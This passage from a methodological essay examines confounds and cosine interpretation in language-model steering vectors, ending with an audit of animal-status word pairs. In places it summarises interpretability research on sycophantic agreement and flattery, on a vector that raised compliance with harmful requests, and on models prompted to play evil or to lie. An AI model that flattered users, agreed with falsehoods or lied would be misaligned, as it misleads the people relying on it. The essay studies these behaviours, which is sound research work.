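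Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour did turn the vector towards that behaviour, and steering with it then produced some of that behaviour too. The effects on steering were mostly small until more than 10 to 20 percent of the pairs were damaged. This suggests that an occasional bad pair does little harm, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a property that separates most of the pairs in a word list.

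### Whether the model encodes the concept the same way everywhere

The formula uses the same t for every pair, which is the third premise. If the model encodes status differently for birds and farm animals, each group has its own t, and the average of the two may not fit either group.

Numbers are a good test because "17" and "seventeen" mean the same thing. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a particular size and compared each neuron's responses to digits with its responses to spelled-out words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the correlation averaged between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So these neurons respond to something about quantity, but their responses also depend on how the number is written.

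*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt, for the same behaviours and in the same model and layer. The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation came from recording the activation at the answer for some prompt types and just before the answer for others. But even among the prompt types recorded just before the answer, the cosines were only 0.32 to 0.44.

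There are two possible explanations. The model may encode the behaviour differently under each prompt type, or each prompt type may add its own unrelated differences to the same target concept t. The second explanation is more favourable to the method and allows a rough calculation. If two vectors of equal length contain t in equal amounts and have nothing else in common, a cosine of 0.4 between them means each has a cosine of √0.4, or about 0.63, with t.

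A researcher can also compare each pair's difference with the average difference. In the same work, steering worked most reliably on the datasets whose differences pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in very different directions, there may be no single direction to find. High agreement is weaker evidence, because a second property shared by all the pairs would also make their differences point the same way.

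### What counts as a confound

A property Z is a confound for a target concept T in a particular contrast if four things are true. The two sides differ in Z on average. The model encodes Z in the activations the researcher uses. Z isn't part of what the researcher means by T. And two examples can differ in T while being equal in Z.

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for "prime number" and pairs 7, 13 and 19 with 8, 14 and 20.

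- Having exactly two divisors is what "prime" means, so it is a component of the concept and can't be a confound.
- Many people consider 13 unlucky. This affects one pair, and its influence shrinks as the list grows, so it is noise.
- Every prime above 2 is odd, so the concept entails oddness. The researcher can't choose even primes, but can choose odd numbers that aren't prime, such as 9, 15 and 21. Oddness is a confound in the first contrast and not in the second.
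- Each prime is smaller than its partner by one. Nothing about primes requires this, so it is an ordinary confound, if a small one.

A second difference between the lists is therefore unavoidable only when each property entails the other. For example, if every prime were odd and every odd number were prime, no list could separate the two properties.

Status is harder, because people disagree about what it includes. If it means rank, pleasantness is a confound, since a feared dictator ranks high and a popular school caretaker may rank low. If it means how warmly people feel about something, pleasantness is close to being a component. Defining animal status as how highly people regard an animal doesn't settle this, because "regard" can mean admiration or affection. A researcher has to choose a definition before building the lists, because otherwise it is too easy to call any overlap found later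 part of the concept.

The model's concept of status might include pleasantness, because the model learned it from texts that praise high-status things. This needs separate evidence, because a contrast in which the high-status words are always the more pleasant ones can't distinguish the two properties.

Social scientists who study how texts affect readers have the same difficulty. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021) argues, for example, that showing people randomly chosen political advertisements doesn't isolate the effect of an attack on a candidate, because the advertisements also differ in other ways. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the assumption that would solve the problem, that any unmeasured features that affect readers are unrelated to the measured ones. In the formula for pairs, the corresponding assumption is that every b̄ⱼ is zero.

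*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself with everything else held fixed. The first needs no adjustment for other features. A similar distinction applies to directions. Confounds don't matter if a researcher claims only to have the direction from the low-status half of these eight words to the high-status half, but they become a problem once the researcher calls it a direction for status and applies it to other texts.

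Even two texts that differ only in one label can have confounds, because readers infer other things from the label. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. A language model has learned many of the same associations, so its activations for the two descriptions may also reflect a difference in location. Since being a democracy doesn't entail a location, the researcher could state the same location in both descriptions.

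A topic that both sides share is a different problem. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) used 290 pairs about corrigibility, meaning willingness to be corrected or changed. All the questions were about changing how a language model behaves, so the paper warns that the vector may include features for computer science. But both sides of each pair contain the same question, so most of the topic should cancel out. The greater risk seems to be that the vector represents consent to a software change rather than corrigibility in general, in which case the third premise would fail.

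### Common kinds of confound

**Word frequency and tokenisation.** Two lists can differ in how common their words are and in how many tokens the words contain. Averaging over different words doesn't remove a frequency difference if the words on one list are generally rarer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies what happens when a prompt redefines a familiar word, uses single-token words where possible and otherwise includes the difference in token count as a variable in its analysis.

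**Topic.** Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an uneven mix of topics can harm steering vectors. They sorted prompts for ten concepts into five topics and built vectors from two datasets of equal size. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. Each vector was the average activation for a concept minus the average over all the concepts.

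With the uneven data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72 percent of its squared length. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Since the repaired vector came from the same uneven examples, this is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. Few real datasets are that uneven by accident, but researchers who don't know about an imbalance won't know which direction to subtract.

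Words for opposite ends of a scale often differ in emotional tone, with one more pleasant than the other. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding a "happiness" vector made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Perhaps cheerful text is also agreeable, and the vector included both qualities.

**Typical contexts.** A model's activation for a word contains information about what tends to come next, so words that appear in different settings also differ in this information. Hiramatsu and colleagues contrasted unsafe with safe conversations and found that the resulting "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing. Chat models learn to refuse unsafe requests, so the model probably learned this association in training. But refusing is distinct from unsafeness, and removing those components changed the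 model's behaviour.

**Style and format.** Sood gives the example of edits that are meant to change one feature but can also make a text longer or more hedged. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) likewise warns that changing one feature of a text can change its topic and meaning. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, in multiple-choice data, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A and others when it was B, depending on the dataset.

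These differences overlap. A technical word may be rare, split into several tokens and appear mostly in formal writing, so matching the lists on one property can leave the other differences unchanged or even increase them.

### How much the words alone give away

One way to check for wording confounds is to train a classifier on the text alone. If word counts are enough to separate the two lists, a probe that separates them using the model's activations may be detecting only the difference in wording, not the concept.

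In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Bianco and Shiller included such a baseline when they studied how Google's Gemma 2 9B represents pain and pleasure. The model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also cause pain, and in others, choosing 2 would also bring pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number or a word such as "mild". Bianco and Shiller trained linear probes to tell the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts using the activation at the last token.

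The probes had a perfect AUC of 1.00 from the first or second layer onwards. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The baseline, which counted words and two-word phrases, had an AUC of 0.259, which is worse than guessing, but reversing its answers gives 0.741. Bianco and Shiller conclude that a substantial part of the signal comes from the wording, and that the probes don't establish a representation of pain and pleasure independent of the words.

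If anything, they could have been more cautious, because they scored the probes on the same prompts they had trained them on. Ten numerical and eight verbal intensities for each of pain and pleasure make only 36 different prompts, while each activation contains thousands of numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

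The baseline's score is also puzzling. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so a classifier that counts words should be able to separate them perfectly. A classifier scored on its own training data also shouldn't do worse than guessing. The figure of 0.741 therefore probably underestimates how well the words alone distinguish the prompts.

The digits are a second confound. Pleasure always goes with option 2 and pain with option 3, so the average difference between the prompts includes any difference between mentioning 2 and mentioning 3. Projections onto the pain-to-pleasure direction correlated with the model's scores for those two answers at up to about 0.985. Bianco and Shiller take this as a sign that the direction is close to the model's decision, but the digits in the prompts could account for some of the correlation. Attaching pain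 to option 2 in half the prompts would help to test this.

### Checks on the pairs

Sood proposes four checks that can reject the idea that a concept has a simple direction. The method takes pairs of texts in which one is an edited version of the other, computes the differences between their activations, and finds the principal components of these differences without centring them. The researcher keeps between one and about ten components and then runs the checks.

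- **Concentration.** How much of the variation in the differences do the chosen components explain, and how much of each difference do they miss? If one component explains little, a single direction is a poor summary.
- **Stability.** Do random halves of the pairs give similar components? Do different templates or subject areas?
- **Alignment.** Does the edited text score higher in each pair, and do bigger changes in the concept, as rated by people or a model, go with bigger changes in score?
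- **Entanglement.** Do the scores also follow changes in length, sentiment or topic, or predict labels for other concepts?

There are three possible outcomes. A "clean" result supports treating the components as the concept, a "noisy" one is only good for exploration, and "no subspace" means the researcher shouldn't claim to have isolated the concept. This is better than simply averaging and reporting the result, because a concept can fail the test. But Sood gives no numerical thresholds and no experiments, so we don't know how often real concepts would pass.

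The checks are also much better at detecting noise than confounds. Suppose every respectful letter is one sentence longer than its partner. The differences would still be concentrated, both halves of the data would contain the extra sentence, and the respectful letter would still score higher every time. The four invented animal pairs from earlier would do well on the first check, with 94 percent of the variation along one component, even though most of the high-status animals are also bigger.

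Entanglement is the only check aimed at this problem, but it can also miss the problem. Sood looks for a correlation between the scores and the changes in length across pairs. If the change in length is the same in every pair, it can't correlate with the scores, so the researcher also needs to check whether the average change in length is zero. A high entanglement score can prevent a "clean" verdict, but the "no subspace" verdict depends only on the other three checks.

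### Removing noise with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called latents, are often easier to interpret than the activation's own numbers. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to filter out what they call noisy features before computing a concept's direction.

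They averaged each latent's value separately over the positive and negative examples. They kept the latents whose two averages differed most (between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 in Llama 3.1 8B), set the rest to zero, and rebuilt the activations. They also added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. They then computed a difference of means or trained a probe on the rebuilt activations in the usual way.

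They tested the vectors on six behaviours with 50 questions each, measuring how much steering raised the share of answers that showed the behaviour. With the best setting for each behaviour, filtering improved the difference of means on five of the six. The increase for sycophancy went from 16 to 26 percentage points with filtering, while for refusal it fell from 34 to 32.

However, choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, and a single question changes the share by two points. Averaged over the six behaviours, the plain difference of means raised the share by 19.7 points, and the filtered versions raised it by 19.0 to 23.3 points across the four settings, so the filter may help a little. For probes, no single setting beat the unfiltered version on average.

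Filtering out latents with small average differences removes noise but not confounds. A property that consistently separates the positive from the negative examples produces a large difference in some latents, and the filter keeps those latents. Using more pairs would also reduce most of the small differences that the filter removes.

Hiramatsu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder in a way that could reveal a confound. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and train the autoencoder on the differences. This splits the overall vector into a small number of components. To find out what each component does, they add it to the model's activations and have another model describe how the answers change. This is how they found the refusal components in the "unsafe" vector. Somebody still has to decide which components belong to the concept, however,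 and if two properties always change together in the data, the autoencoder may put them in the same component.

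## What it means when one direction projects onto another

The cosine between a direction for animal status and a direction for compassion is hard to interpret, because it adds up everything the two directions have in common.

Suppose each direction is a sum of properties, as in the formula for pairs, and that every property has its own perpendicular axis of length one. If direction d contains an amount aⱼ of property j and direction c contains an amount bⱼ, then

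d · c = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ

Each property contributes to the projection the product of its amounts in the two directions. The property may be a concept that the researcher meant both directions to contain, a confound such as formality that both contrasts share, or a component that most activations have, whatever the text is about.

These common components can be very large. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens, which makes unrelated words look alike. Subtracting one side of a contrast from the other removes such a component only if both sides have the same amount of it. If all activations are near 100 on one coordinate, but the high-status words average 101 and the low-status words 99, a difference of 2 remains. This is small compared with 100, but it could be as large as the whole effect of status on the other coordinates.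 A similar imbalance in the compassion contrast would then give the two directions a cosine unrelated to either concept.

Two axes may also overlap because a model can represent different concepts along similar directions. This could explain the overlaps between word axes that matched human ratings, such as the one between beautiful and kind. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports overlaps between directions for personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the trait directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, so the final method did this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Some of the overlap was therefore probably part of how the model represents the traits, although changing the directions that much could weaken steering for other reasons.

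### A constructed example with four axes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the relevant part of a model's activation space has four perpendicular axes, for status, pleasantness, association with suffering, and care (concern for someone's welfare), in that order.

The status direction is d = (2, 1, −2, 0). The high-status animals rank higher than their partners and are somewhat more pleasant. They are less associated with suffering, since texts about pigs and rats often mention slaughter or laboratories. The compassion direction is c = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). Compassionate responses express more care than indifferent ones and mention suffering more.

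Multiplying d and c entry by entry gives 0, 0, −1.6 and 0, which add up to −1.6. The length of d is √(4 + 1 + 4 + 0) = 3, and the length of c is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The cosine is −1.6 / (3 × 1) = −0.53, and all of it comes from the suffering axis.

The table shows what happens when parts of the example change.

| Change | d | c | Dot product | Lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 3 and 1 | −0.53 |
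| d also contains care | (2, 1, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0 | √10 ≈ 3.16 and 1 | −0.32 |
| As above, without the suffering axis | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | √6 ≈ 2.45 and 0.6 | +0.41 |
| d contains more status | (6, 1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | √41 ≈ 6.40 and 1 | −0.25 |
| d contains more suffering and care | (2, 1, −3, 4) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 | √30 ≈ 5.48 and 1 | 0 |

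The first cosine is negative even though d has no care component, so it doesn't show that the model has less compassion for high-status animals. In the second row, high-status animals are associated with more care than the others, but the cosine is still negative because the suffering axis contributes −1.6 and the care axis only +0.6. Removing the suffering axis from both directions in that row makes the cosine positive.

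The size of the cosine is no easier to interpret. The fourth row has the same amount of suffering as the first, but its cosine is less than half as large because d is longer. In the last row, both directions have large components of suffering and care, but their contributions to the cosine cancel. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't show that two directions have nothing in common.

Whether −0.53 is a mistake depends on what the researcher claims. They could correctly say that this model associates low-status animals with suffering, which might be worth knowing. Someone who defines compassion as a response to suffering could count the suffering axis as part of the concept. However, a caring reply and an indifferent one can mention the same amount of suffering, so suffering is a confound for a researcher who wants to measure care.

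Projection also differs from the cosine. Projecting d onto c gives −1.6, while projecting c onto d, with d scaled to length one, gives −0.53. A projection grows with the length of the direction being projected, so projections of different directions onto compassion are comparable only if those directions are equally long.

The cosine of +0.41 describes only what is left of the compassion direction c after removing the suffering axis, which made up 64 percent of c's squared length.

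In a real model, nobody knows the axes in advance, so *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses the directions themselves. It takes three vectors for different mechanisms of empathy, subtracts from each the part that a combination of the other two can account for, and recomputes the cosines. This shows whether each vector has a part the others lack, but the new cosines don't measure the remaining overlap. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting from each its projection onto the other leaves vectors with a cosine of −0.5. For three vectors that all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, the result is −0.33. The subtraction itself causes the change of sign, whatever the vectors represent. Removing a separate third axis from both vectors, as in the earlier example, doesn't cause this.

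### What to expect by chance

Before explaining a cosine, a researcher should check that it is further from zero than chance would produce. The simplest baseline is a random direction. The squared entries of a vector of length one add up to one, so in 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4,096. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016. By this standard, a cosine of −0.53 is 34 standard deviations from zero, and even 0.05 looks significant.

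Researchers do use this baseline. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions and notes that a cosine above 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations. (This is true for the largest of these models. For the smallest it is about two and a half.)

The baseline is too lenient because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Differences between activations tend to point along the directions with the most variation, so two contrasts can overlap there even if they have no concept in common. One way to quantify this is the participation ratio, which *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) uses as a measure of effective dimensionality. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, the ratio is

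(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective number of dimensions is the squared sum of the variances in each dimension divided by the sum of their squares. It is 4,096 when all 4,096 dimensions have equal variance, but only about 40 when ten dimensions hold half of the variance and the rest share the other half equally. The typical cosine between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with mean zero is roughly one divided by the square root of this number, so it is about 0.016 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

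Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 128 pairs designed to reduce sycophancy, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions. They also generated 320 random directions by each of three methods and computed the cosine of each with the difference-of-means direction.

| How they made the random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of cosines of 0.5 or more |
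|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components of the activations | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| From the real pairs, swapping the two sides of each pair at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The second row implies that the real direction lay almost entirely in a small part of the space. If a direction lies wholly within eight dimensions, its cosines with random directions in those dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value of 0.338 is close to this, so about nine tenths of the real direction's squared length lay within those eight of the 5,120 dimensions.

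In the third row, a coin flip decides which side of each pair counts as positive, so the labels are meaningless. A quarter of the resulting directions still had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real direction. Using more pairs doesn't narrow the spread of cosines. Random swapping makes the average difference shorter as the number of pairs grows, but its component along the real direction shrinks at the same rate. Luo and colleagues simulated the same procedure for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, and the standard deviation of the cosine was between 0.44 and 0.92.

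This last baseline is stricter than necessary for most comparisons, because the random directions come from the same pairs as the real direction. Contrasts built from different texts should overlap less. But if the cosines between an animal status direction and meaningless directions were spread nearly as widely, −0.53 would be unremarkable.

A similar problem arises when researchers compare whole models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how far the six main directions along which words differ in one family of models overlap with those in another. The overlap was 0.698. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.025, but randomising only the direction of each word's displacement, while keeping its size, reduced it only to 0.636. About 91 percent of the overlap therefore came from the sizes of the displacements rather than from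 shared directions.

For word pairs, a natural baseline is random pairs of words. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used this baseline with the unembedding matrix, a table with one row per token that a model uses at the end to turn an activation into a score for every token. For each of 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones such as verb forms, the paper took a set of word pairs and averaged the difference between the two words' rows. It then compared these concept vectors with 1,000 differences between the rows of random tokens, in four models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

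The score measures where a vector lies relative to the variation in the matrix. It is zero if the vector is spread over the directions in proportion to their variance, positive if more of it lies along the high-variance directions, and negative if more lies along the low-variance ones. The random pairs averaged between −0.07 and −0.12 and the concept pairs between +0.05 and +0.10, a clear difference in all four models. Random vectors not built from words scored between −0.16 and −0.28 across a larger set of models. So differences between random words already lie more along the high-variance directions than arbitrary vectors do, and differences between concept pairs lie along them more still.

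The comparison is imperfect because the random differences seem to come from single pairs, while each concept vector is an average of up to 228, and averaging could itself change the score. The study also didn't compute cosines between concepts, so its results can't replace the figure of 0.016. The pattern changes inside the model, where concept directions built from activations were tilted toward the low-variance directions of the same matrix. Their average score was −0.28 over 17 models, and in 13 of the 17 the tilt was stronger than for random vectors. A baseline from one part of a model is therefore unreliable for another.

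For animal status, a researcher could repeatedly replace the animals with random nouns, keeping the same template, layer and number of pairs, and compute each resulting direction's cosine with the compassion direction. If the observed cosine of −0.53 were far outside the range of these cosines, chance or a component common to most activations would be unlikely to explain it. The test wouldn't rule out a shared confound such as association with suffering, because random nouns wouldn't differ consistently in that association.

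### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

The cosine between two directions can also change greatly from one layer to another. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's agreement with a user who is wrong, which they called sycophantic, to its agreement with a user who is right, which they called genuine. In both cases the model repeats the user's answer. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and ask what the model thinks. They used one dataset of arithmetic problems and eight of simple facts, and included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They also added flattery to some responses to get a third direction for praise.

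For each behaviour, dataset and layer, one study computed the difference between the mean activations for responses with and without the behaviour. It then found the main direction shared across the nine datasets for each behaviour and compared these directions between behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.07 at layer 25, and the directions became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

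The early overlap is real, because the activations at that depth distinguish agreement from disagreement but not right claims from wrong ones, so both contrasts find the same difference. This is a finding about how the model processes a claim, but it would be an error to use the early direction to detect sycophancy, because it would also flag a model for correctly agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 is 6.

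Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude from the later layers that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations. The drop to 0.07 does show that the model distinguishes them, but there is a simpler account of how. Suppose the model has one axis for whether it agrees and a second, perpendicular axis for whether the claim is true, with nothing specific to sycophancy. Let the truth axis be t times as strong as the agreement axis, and suppose there are equally many examples of all four combinations. Then the direction for sycophantic agreement is (1, −t), the direction for genuine agreement is (1, t), and their cosine is

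(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

This falls from 0.99 to 0.07 as t rises from 0.07 to 0.93. The measured change could therefore happen without any loss of the shared agreement component, if the model computes between layers 10 and 25 whether the claim is true. The partial realignment afterwards would mean that truth becomes weaker again relative to agreement.

The researchers also removed the directions for genuine agreement from the activations, and sycophantic agreement was still detectable in the later layers. The two-axis account could also explain this result, because (1, −t) and (1, t) are nearly perpendicular when t is close to one, so removing one would leave the other almost unchanged. There is good evidence that a model can distinguish the two behaviours, but weaker evidence that it has a separate mechanism for each.

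The cosine between the directions for two related behaviours can also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in to a user on a matter of fact with giving in on a matter of opinion. Each type had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations, matched for average length. The cosine between the two difference-of-means directions was +0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

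Baez and colleagues also trained probes on one type and tested them on the other. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.87 and 0.91 in the two directions, not far below the 0.93 and 0.98 for probes tested on their own type. In Llama, it fell from about 0.91 to 0.61 and 0.70. This supports a real difference between the models. It also shows that a small negative cosine means little, since Llama's probes for one type still detected the other better than chance. Baez and colleagues caution that some differences between their datasets probably remain, despite controls for topic, length and phrasing. They also compared the two vectors at only one layer in each model, chosen for its steering effect. Because the other study found changes across layers, part of the gap between Gemma and Llama could come from that choice.

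### A preference vector that separates true from false

A direction sometimes responds to something it wasn't trained on. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents what a model prefers to do. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, using pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks that included maths problems, creative writing and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a score for how much the model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the scores from the activation at the end of the prompt. The probe's weights are the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and it stayed above 0.83 on topics left out of the probe's training.

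The researchers then applied the probe to 500 true and 500 false statements of common knowledge. It separated the two groups by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, although it was not trained to label statements as true or false. The preference vector therefore seems to overlap with a more general distinction between good and bad, with true statements on the good side.

One explanation is that the probe detects kinds of text that the model usually prefers, and true statements happen to resemble them. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the model's preferences. They gave the model a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence expressed either a liking or a dislike for a topic, and looked at which of 50 tasks gained the most from the change. The task that matched the topic came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

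They also compared harmful with harmless tasks. Gemma's probe normally scored the harmful ones 4.52 points lower, but when they prompted Gemma to play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. Under the same prompt, a probe trained to predict the same preferences from another model's summary of the text still scored the harmful tasks 1.01 points lower. This is fairly strong evidence that the vector follows what the model currently favours. But the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when they read the activation at the end of the model's response. In Qwen, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

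The evidence on truth is weaker. Prompting Gemma to lie compulsively reversed the preference vector's separation of true from false statements, from +1.9 to −1.84. But the text-only probe separated them about as well under normal conditions, and it could also reverse when Gemma was prompted to lie. The wording of the statements and instructions may therefore explain some of the overlap between truth and preference.

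The overlap between preference and a broader good–bad distinction looks more like a finding than an error. A preference is an evaluation, so a preference direction should also respond to other things the model evaluates. One would expect the changes with persona for the same reason. The overlap would still cause errors for anyone using the direction only to measure which tasks a model likes. A task might get a low score because it contains a false statement, even if the model would be happy to do it.

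Gilg and colleagues measured these overlaps through the probe's scores. Another of their results shows that a cosine could have missed them. They trained separate probes on the preferences of seven personas in Gemma. The cosines between the probes' weights averaged only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. For every pair of personas, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the other persona's preferences than the two personas' preferences did with each other.

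Scores on two perpendicular directions can be correlated when activations vary more along some coordinates than others. Take the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that activations have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the coordinates. The scores on the two directions are x + y and x − y. Their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.8. A researcher who finds a low cosine between a status direction and a compassion direction would therefore still have to score the same texts on both to find out whether high scores on one tend to go with high scores on the other.

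## Animal status and compassion

An animal's "status" can mean its prestige or its moral standing, which is how much people think its welfare matters. Prestigious animals such as lions and eagles appear on coats of arms, while rats and pigeons rarely do. Moral standing is different, and many people who would never hurt a dog eat pigs. Psychologists tend to mean moral standing. Leach, for instance, cites a 2021 paper by Krings, Dhont and Salmen on the "moral divide between high- and low-status animals".

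Some animals rank differently in prestige than in moral standing. A shark has more prestige than a hamster, but most people would probably be more upset to see someone kill the hamster. Of the four example pairs, dog/pig differs mainly in moral standing, while horse/donkey, eagle/pigeon and lion/rat differ mainly in prestige. Their average therefore mixes two concepts, and only moral standing is obviously connected to compassion.

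### Concern and value in everyday English

Leach measured how closely English words for different animals are associated with concern and value, using seven sets of word vectors trained on websites, news, Wikipedia, Twitter, film and television scripts, old books, and recorded speech. The concern score was an animal word's average cosine similarity with words such as "care", "sympathy" and "compassion", minus its average cosine similarity with words such as "apathy", "disregard" and "neglect". The value score was calculated the same way, using words such as "precious" and "important" against words such as "worthless" and "inferior".

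They then compared four groups: companion animals (cats, dogs and horses), appealing wild animals (dolphins, chimps, bears and kangaroos), food animals (such as pigs, cows and chickens), and unappealing wild animals (such as snakes, snails and frogs). The table gives the differences in standard deviations. An asterisk means the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

| Comparison | Concern | Value |
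|---|---|---|
| Companion minus food animals | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Companion minus appealing wild animals | 0.79 | 0.19* |
| Companion minus unappealing wild animals | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Appealing wild minus food animals | −0.36 | 0.44* |
| Appealing wild minus unappealing wild animals | −0.14* | 0.41 |

The fourth row suggests that the two kinds of status can rank animals in opposite orders. Appealing wild animals scored lower than food animals on concern, but probably higher on value. Leach suggests that people feel concern for companion animals because they live with them and look after them, and value animals like dolphins for qualities such as intelligence or beauty. Of the two scores, value is closer to prestige, though not quite the same, since the word list includes "cherish". The scores are also far from independent, with a correlation of 0.60.

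The reversal on concern is weaker evidence than the results for companion animals. It comes from a set of six additional comparisons and has a p-value of 0.028, whereas a standard correction for six comparisons would require about 0.008. The word lists also differ in how many young animals they include. Six of the 19 words for food animals name young ones ("lamb", "calf", "chick" and their plurals), as do four of the ten for companion animals ("kitten", "puppy" and their plurals), but none of the words for wild animals do. Words for young animals probably appear near "care" whatever the species, so this difference alone could bring food animals closer to concern than dolphins and bears.

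Some of the animal names also have other meanings, as in "bear responsibility", "duck a question" and "swing a bat". A word-vector program that ignores capital letters gives turkey the bird and Turkey the country the same vector.

An animal name's closeness to "care" also doesn't mean that writers care about the animal. The researchers counted "neglect" as a word for indifference, but people who write about neglected horses are usually concerned about them. Still, the gap between companion and food animals on both scores is good evidence that people write about them differently in English, and language models learn from this kind of text.

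### An audit of the four pairs

Before building a status direction, a researcher can note which animal in each pair has more of some other property, as the table does for the four example pairs. The entries are rough judgements about English-speaking countries today, and someone else might fill in a few differently. A dash means little difference.

| Property | dog, pig | horse, donkey | eagle, pigeon | lion, rat |
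|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildness | – | – | eagle | lion |
| Size | pig | horse | eagle | lion |
| Danger | dog | – | eagle | lion |
| Disgust | pig | – | pigeon | rat |
| Use as food | pig | – | pigeon | – |
| Use as an insult | pig | donkey | pigeon | rat |
| Mention beside suffering or welfare | both | both | – | rat |

In all four pairs, the low-status animal's name is more common as an insult, though two of the differences are small because "dog" is also an insult and "pigeon" is mostly an old-fashioned one. The low-status animal is more likely to cause disgust in three pairs, and the high-status animal is more dangerous in three. These differences are systematic. People call each other rats partly because they look down on rats, so a longer list of animals chosen for low status would include more insults.

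Size is easier to fix. The dog is smaller than the pig, and a few more pairs like this would even out the sizes. But adding pairs with farmed animals would worsen the difference in use as food.

The last row is the most important for a comparison with compassion, and the hardest to fill in by judgement. The four-axis example was based on the assumption that high-status animals are less associated with suffering, but English texts also describe a lot of cruelty to dogs and horses. A researcher could count how often each name occurs within, say, ten words of "suffering", "cruelty", "slaughter" or "rescue". They should count each of these four words separately, because a report on pig slaughter may express no sympathy, while an article about a rescued dog usually does.

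### How language models treat different animals

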